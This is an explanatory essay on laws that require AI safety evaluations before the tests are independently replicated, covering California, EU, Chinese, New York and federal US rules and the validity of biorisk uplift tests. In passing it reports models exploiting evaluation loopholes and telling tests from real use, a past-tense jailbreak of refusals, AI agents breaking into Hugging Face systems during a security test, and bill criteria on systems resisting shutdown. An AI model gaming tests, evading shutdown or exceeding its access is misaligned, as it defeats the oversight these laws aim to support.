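# Requiring AI Safety Tests by Law Before They Are Independently Replicated

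## What an AI safety evaluation is and why laws may require one before it has been checked

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, tends to behave dangerously, or has safeguards that work. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before release, mostly by choice. Some legislators want to make them compulsory. A mandate is a legal duty for a developer to run an evaluation, meet a standard for evaluations, publish the results or submit to outside review. Researchers still dispute what many of the tests measure, and outside teams have repeated few of the results.

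California came close to a broad mandate in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Each developer would have had to write and follow its own safety protocol, assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" (mass casualties from a biological weapon, for example), and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

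Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His more concrete objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost, although a smaller specialised model might turn out just as dangerous, and this could make the public feel safer than it was. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that he was already working on such an analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others.

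Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the charge in a press release from the California State Senate. He argued that leading AI researchers had helped to craft the bill, and that without it the public had only voluntary promises that nobody could enforce. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the governor's objection hard to reconcile with a bill that let each developer choose its own protocol. The bill indeed named no test, but it made release depend on a judgement of risk, which somebody would have had to reach using the tests then available. A month before the veto, in Frazier, Jones and Patja's podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (2024), Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted that anyone could do this. He said a test might show that a model had stored certain knowledge, but nobody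 knew how to estimate the chance of a mass-casualty event from that result.

### What the tests measure and who runs them

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when people try to get the most out of it. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model answers questions about laboratory problems by picking every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists.

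A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

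A safeguard evaluation measures whether a model's protections hold against a user trying to get past them. The tester takes a harmful request that the model refuses and rewords it. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got around the refusal just by putting the request in the past tense.

The distinction between capability and propensity goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies, universities and institutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates the reason for making it, which is that a system's ability to complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. Test results also depend on whether safeguards such as filters are on. Testing with the filters off shows the most a model could do for someone who defeated them, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary user would encounter.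 A law has to settle which of these tests must measure, but SB 1047 left that mostly to developers, whose testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate".

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Jones pointed out that a company testing its own model on a public question set has picked the test and can see the answers. Government institutes can write tests that the company has never seen. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its US counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5, after its developer, Anthropic, voluntarily gave them early access.

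The remaining group is outside organisations, which vary in how independent they are. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial described below. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

### Validity, reproduction and replication in one example

Suppose a legislator worries that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. Two research teams published very different measurements of uplift in February 2026.

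In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience as they worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to use leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They received only safety training and a short introduction to using AI models. Their tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

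The trial detected no uplift, which is a weaker finding than showing that there was none. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated the effect at 1.4 times the success rate for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

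Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about work done entirely on a computer, using exam questions, design problems and coding tasks in biology. Their novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a slightly smaller change than most people would picture from that odds ratio.

The legislator should judge which of these results are worrying by their validity, the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Here the conclusion is about weapons, and no ethical experiment can have novices build one. Both teams therefore used proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity. Answering questions about virology is a distant proxy, since a person can know what to do and still contaminate the cells. Growing cells and producing a harmless virus is a closer one, but Hong and colleagues left out buying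 the materials and setting up a laboratory, and they kept the steps separate. They caution against reading their result as a worst case. Their participants may also have got less out of the models than more practised users would; 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

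Reproduction means getting the same result from the original materials and method. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code with instructions for rerunning it. Someone who reruns it and gets 5.2% and 6.6% confirms the team's arithmetic but learns nothing new about novices.

Independent replication requires much more. A team with no stake in the first result must test the same claim afresh and reach a compatible result. Replicating the trial by Hong and colleagues would take new novices, a different laboratory and different staff. The trial ran at one site, so local conditions, such as the equipment or the kind of student who answers an advertisement in Boston, could have shaped the outcome. Zhang and colleagues measured different tasks, so their study is neither a successful replication nor a failed one, and the two results can both be true. They call the step from computer work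 to the laboratory an urgent open question.

Replicable results are also harder to obtain than replicable procedures. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep records of their tests with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", but the clause did not require anyone to repeat a test before a developer relied on its result.

### The risk, the test and the law

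Arguments about mandates tend to conflate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether the test detects it, and whether a law should require the test. Evidence on one question often doesn't settle the others. For instance, the laboratory trial provides some evidence about how much mid-2025 models helped novices and how accurately written exams predict that help, but none about whether a fine for skipping the exam would do any good.

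Newsom is a clear example of someone who acknowledged the risk but rejected the law. A commentary in the newsletter Transformer, written soon after the veto, took a similar view of the science but reached a different conclusion. It discussed "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular protections if a model reaches some dangerous capability. The commentator thought the danger serious enough to justify a legal framework at once, because companies under competitive pressure drop their promises and legislation is slow. But writing particular if-then commitments into law seemed premature to the commentator, since nobody knew well enough which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. The commentator instead favored requiring companies to adopt and keep commitments while letting them decide the content, and read SB 1047 as doing this.

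Two people who agreed that the risk was real and the tests immature could still disagree about the same bill, because they differed on how much lawmakers need to know about a test before they require companies to do some testing. According to the commentator, the commitments could suit even someone who doubts the risk, because if dangerous capabilities never appear, the conditions never apply and companies lose only the cost of a plan and some regular tests.

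Whether a test detects the risk also depends on what an official wants to do with the result. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Jones thought the evaluations of 2024 were useful for seeing where problems might arise and for investigating a specific concern about a specific model, but nowhere near ready to certify that a model is safe. The science has improved since then, but so have the models. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models exploit loopholes in evaluations and now distinguish tests from real use more often. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world.

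Developers have still acted on inconclusive tests. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. A few jurisdictions have since begun to require such practices by law.

### Why replication comes late, and what can go wrong meanwhile

Replication is slow in most sciences, and with frontier models it usually comes after the decision it might have informed. Outside teams depend on the access developers grant, because training their own copy of a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The test materials can also be hazardous. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left operational detail out of their paper, and some of their question sets are private, so a second team could not replicate the work from the paper alone.

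Trials are also hard to repeat because new models keep replacing the ones tested. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Two newer models came out during the trial, and participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A faithful repeat would need models that few people still use, and a repeat with current models would test a somewhat different claim.

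A legislature that must decide before a test has been replicated risks either requiring a bad test or failing to require a useful one. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

A law might require developers to give every new model a written virology exam and hold back any model that beats the experts. If exam scores overstate what novices can do at a laboratory bench with a model's help, as the trial suggests they may, the law would produce false positives, flagging safe models as dangerous and denying them to medical researchers and others. The exam could also produce false negatives, passing dangerous models, if its questions miss what a patient user could draw out over several weeks. The developer would then hold an official pass, and the public would have the false sense of security that Newsom warned about.

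The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, and developers have since replaced the models it covered, so its result of 5.2% against 6.6% doesn't show that testing is unnecessary. If a legislator dropped the idea of testing and a later model did give novices real help, the state would have no required test to detect this before release. The commentator in Transformer worried that a legislature would start work only when the warning sign appeared, and allowed another 24 months for it to pass a law.

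## What laws and bills require: fixed tests, duties to evaluate and outside review

Laws can address testing in several ways, which differ most in how much unsettled science they turn into a legal rule. A law can specify the test, including the number of questions and the passing score. It can require developers to evaluate their models well but let them choose the tests, or it can require only that they publish what they did. It can also leave the judgement to an outside reviewer, either a licensed private body or a government agency. By December 2026, each of these approaches was in force somewhere or before the US Congress, which had not enacted any of the frontier-model bills described below.

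### Fixed tests in China and New York City

China's rules are the most literal example of a safety test required by law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of any public service that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets out the assessment in detail. Each provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as content the state considers subversive, discrimination and violations of privacy. The provider then draws at least 1,000 of these questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable. Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank and at most 5% in the other, so a provider can't pass by having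 the model refuse everything. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but regulators use it when they decide on registrations.

The sample is large enough to distinguish services just above the pass mark from those just below it. If the questions are drawn at random, a service that answers acceptably 92% of the time would pass about 99 times in 100, and one that does so 88% of the time would pass about 3 times in 100. But these odds only hold for the provider's own question bank. Two providers with different banks can both report 90% without being equally safe, and passing on questions about politics and discrimination is no evidence of whether a service would help someone make a virus.

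New York City's Local Law 144 specifies a metric but sets no passing score. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

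Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the city didn't have to decide which ratio proves discrimination. Under it, an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish the number and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers owe to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to count. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance."

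The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The required calculation, dividing one selection rate by another, is simple, so better science would have done little for this law. The law was weak because employers decided whether it applied to them and the city hardly checked.

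### The European duty to evaluate well

The European Union's AI Act sets a standard for testing without specifying which tests to use. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025.

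The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out the duty in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories commit to evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An internally valid result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. For this, the Code suggests large enough samples, adequate statistical power and keeping test questions out of the training data. An externally valid result indicates how the model behaves outside the test. A reproducible result can be obtained again with the same data, code and conditions.

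These terms are hard to meet. A developer relying on a study as small as the laboratory trial of novices would have trouble claiming adequate statistical power. External validity is even harder to show for weapons, because testers can use only proxies.

The Code also commits signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searches early and openly and finds nobody qualified. The second exception reflects a shortage of qualified evaluators. Outside evaluators may run a different test from the developer's, and the Code doesn't require a second team to repeat the first team's result before release.

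The Commission, acting through its AI Office, judges whether a developer has done enough. It has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The meaning of "state of the art" changes with the science, so the Commission doesn't need a new law every time a test goes out of date. But a developer can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the Commission. The word "standardised" adds to the difficulty, since few standardised protocols exist and European work on standards for the Act is running late. If the Commission and a developer went to court over a virology test, the judges would have to decide what counted as good practice before virologists had agreed on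 it.

### Disclosure and audit in the American states

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing SB 1047, writes far fewer scientific requirements into California law than the earlier bill would have. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

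A developer that ran a weak test and described it honestly could comply with SB 53. Critics may see this as a large gap, but it also means California didn't need to decide whether any test was valid. The state gets a public record it can use to hold companies to their own procedures, which is close to what the Transformer commentator favoured after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes. California added two more laws in 2026 about reviewers, SB 813 on independent verification organizations and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

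Not every state has moved towards more testing. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports, but he plans to bring it back.

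At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia said Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits compulsory, and how to avoid conflicts of interest if companies choose and pay their own auditors. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. His members would prefer lighter rules, but he is right that "audit" covers very different jobs. An accountant can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing any biology, but judging whether those tests were good enough requires extensive knowledge of the subject.

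### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires both jobs and gives them to different reviewers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as already including independent verification and a three-year limit on state laws.

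The FRONTIER Act would set three tiers of duties for developers, each adding to the one below. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report at release, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. The next tier covers developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish and follow a risk framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they had followed it. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

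The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Companies in this tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a government licence, to assess whether their framework and protections are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, recommend corrections and state any limits on its access. It would examine models that a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

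The bill doesn't name a test for the verifier to use. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, along with a plan for keeping them current. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and could call on expert panels for advice. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

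This arrangement allows several methods to compete and makes a bad one easier to drop than if Congress had written it into the statute. But two verifiers could use different methods and reach different conclusions about similar models, and the bill doesn't require anyone to compare them. An official would also have to judge a verifier's plan adequate "to ensure" sufficient safety before the verifier had assessed anything under it, even though its methods might never have been replicated.

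The verifier must apply an even harder standard, under which protection is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through specified kinds of incident.

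Suppose, for example, that a verifier expects a model to bring $10 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will contribute to a pandemic costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so the protections are inadequate. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $2 billion and the same protections are adequate. A verifier can't currently determine which probability is right from an exam score or a laboratory trial. Elliot Jones had made much the same complaint about SB 1047, and the FRONTIER Act moves that judgement from the developer to the verifier without making it easier. The definition could also be surprisingly permissive. On a plain reading, it could allow a 10% chance of a $1 billion accident, because the expected loss is $100 million and a popular model's benefits could easily exceed that.

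A poor report from the verifier would not stop a release by itself. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, with the burden of proof on the Secretary, and could then go to court. A developer that broke its duties under the bill would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Trahan's office, a developer that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

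The verification duty would also begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, so it could start very late if no applicant had an adequate method. The other duties would not depend on a verifier being licensed.

Supporters and critics have mostly argued about institutions. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no route for reporting violations and would override state safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which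 every other under secretary in the department needs. This matters especially in this bill because so much of the scientific judgement would fall to that one official.

The bill has changed since July but has not advanced far. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.

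On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewrite. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Under the rewrite, a state law would still apply if it protected people more than the federal one, which is called floor preemption. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

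A federal floor would let states try stricter tests than Congress requires. But if one state required an exam and another required a laboratory trial, courts would have to decide which was more protective than the federal rule, and that depends on which detects more danger.

### Government review before release

Other members of Congress want the government to do the testing instead. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially changed version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer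 would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

Under one important exception, MeriTalk reports, the developer could release the model anyway if the government failed to finish its review in time. This protects companies from an agency that stalls and keeps a shortage of government testers from blocking releases indefinitely. But it also means that a dangerous model could be released because the NSA was short of staff. A deadline of one or two months would also leave little time for anyone to repeat a surprising result. The novice trial alone ran for about eight weeks, not counting recruitment or data analysis.

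Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons test is secret. Requiring them also makes replication harder, since few outside scientists could see the method or rerun it.

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the work to the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that didn't take part couldn't release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Because the ban is for refusing to take part,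 the bill doesn't depend on a valid passing score. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. This bill comes closer than any other federal proposal to using a mandate to improve the tests, although companies would have to give up a great deal for an experiment.

Senate leaders were discussing a third version in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text, and one of their main disagreements was over who would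 run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. A duty of care does not specify a testing method in advance, but a court hearing a challenge would probably need to consider one.

Some bills instead define the systems they cover by what those systems can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress created a new safety agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria, including whether a system can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. An official would need evaluations of all of these to know whether the ban applied. A bill of this kind would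 still lead to a dispute over testing if a company denied that its model met the definition.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will sit in the new House and has proposed safety standards with independent verification. At the Washington panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive law within a year.

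### Voluntary testing and the call for compulsion

Federal testing is currently voluntary. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing or approval. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains that the order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and willing companies share and fix software vulnerabilities. The NSA bill would make a review of about the same length mandatory.

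Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the promise. An immature test does less damage under a voluntary accord because everyone can drop it when it fails. But they can also drop a good test that is inconvenient, which was Wiener's complaint about voluntary promises in 2024.

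At least one of the companies says it wants more than this. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Earlier in the year, the company had set out a blueprint for a federal framework, with evaluations for severe risks, comparable public reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, replied in June that these central requirements relied on methods and documents "that do not yet exist". It thought some of the duties had to come before others, although the blueprint looked like a simple list.

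The objection applies to the bills in Congress to different degrees. A developer can publish its framework, report incidents and let an auditor check its records before scientists agree on any test. Without such agreement, a verifier can't say whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and neither can an agency with 30 days to decide whether to recommend changes. The table gives the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

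| Rule and status | Who tests | Method | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025, in force | Provider | At least 1,000 questions from its own bank; 90% acceptable answers | Internet regulator | Affects registration |
| New York City Local Law 144, in force | Independent auditor | Impact ratio, no minimum | City checks for audit and notices | Fines for missing audit or notices |
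| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Developer; outside evaluators under the Code | State of the art, chosen by developer | European Commission | Fines, restriction or recall |
| California SB 53, in force; New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | Developer's published framework | State officials | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties or framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July text; under revision | Developer; licensed verifier for the largest | Verifier's own plan, approved by Under Secretary | Verifier, then Secretary of Commerce | Corrections, penalties, temporary suspension |
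| American AI Security Act, in House committees | NSA | Review of weapons and cyber capabilities in 30 to 60 days | NSA | Release after changes, or if the government misses its deadline |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, not enacted | Department of Energy | Federal testing programme | Department of Energy | No release without taking part |
| Executive Order 14409, in force | Government, if developer agrees | Access for up to 30 days | No approval decision | No legal bar to release |

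## Checking whether a test measures the danger the law is about

Almost every rule described above leaves an official, a verifier or a judge to decide whether a test is good enough. They can do much of this without knowing much biology or computer science. They should write down the claim the law needs and what the testers did, list each inference between the two, and ask what evidence supports it.

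In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) condense this into three questions for policymakers: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? They apply these to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. They judge a high score to be good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three subjects. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer hard scientific questions in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions. It is hardly any evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, though some developers have claimed that ability on the basis of a high score. The same score supports these claims to different degrees, so anyone who calls a test valid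 has to say which claim it is valid for.

A claim such as "the model is safe" is too vague to test, and "the model gives no uplift" isn't much better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that AI safety researchers use "uplift" with risk in mind, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain from AI. For the virus example, a testable claim might be that an untrained person with the model is less than twice as likely to make a dangerous virus as the same person with only the internet. This version specifies the people, the task, the comparison and the amount. Science can't settle the amount, though. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have reached no consensus on how much help to novices would be meaningful, so a legislator who wants a threshold will have to choose one.

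Salaudeen and colleagues suggest five checks on what people infer from a test's results. A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, so an exam on making viruses would lack it if the exam left out DNA assembly. It has criterion validity if its results agree with a measure that researchers already trust, and construct validity if it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at multiple-choice exams. The fourth check is external validity, which the European Code also includes. The fifth, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the score.

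One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. Scores on two virology tests should rise and fall together, and neither should track an unrelated test too closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for the AI testing group METR (2026) that many benchmark scores seem highly correlated across subjects. He sees this as a reason to think that one good trial can inform judgements about other dangers. The correlation also suggests that a virology exam may partly measure a model's general capability.

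### How much evidence tests usually come with

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, had been through these checks. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed.

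Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often in benchmarks for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever datasets were easily available, and another 27% took some. To show why this is a problem, Bean and colleagues use the example of a maths exam that bars calculators. Its writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

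Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for any law with a pass mark. If one model gets 70% on a 200-question test and another gets 75% on a different draw of 200 questions, the gap could easily be due to chance.

These counts are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and most were not safety tests. But developers and verifiers choose tests from literature like this, so an official who sees a benchmark's name in a safety report shouldn't assume that anyone has shown what it measures.

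### The assumptions behind a pass

A model passes a safety test when the testers don't find a dangerous ability, so a low score on a virology exam is a pass. Testers usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. They hold the model back if it succeeds and treat it as safe if it doesn't. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions that must be true for a pass to show that the model is safe.

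Testers need to think of every serious route to harm. This is difficult even for biology, where specialists disagree about what stops people from carrying out attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says, "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." The laboratory trial covered one route, a novice learning to do bench work. Righetti thinks a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

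The proxy task must also be one that any dangerous model could pass. If a model could be useless at fixing failed experiments but still help someone follow a published recipe, a low score on a troubleshooting exam would be little evidence that the model is safe. Testers must also have elicited the model's abilities thoroughly, or they may mistake their own lack of skill for the model's.

Officials need a different assumption to call a model dangerous because it does well on the proxy task. They must believe that nothing else would prevent the harm. A low score on a written exam might therefore be enough to clear a model, even if a high score would be a poor reason to ban one.

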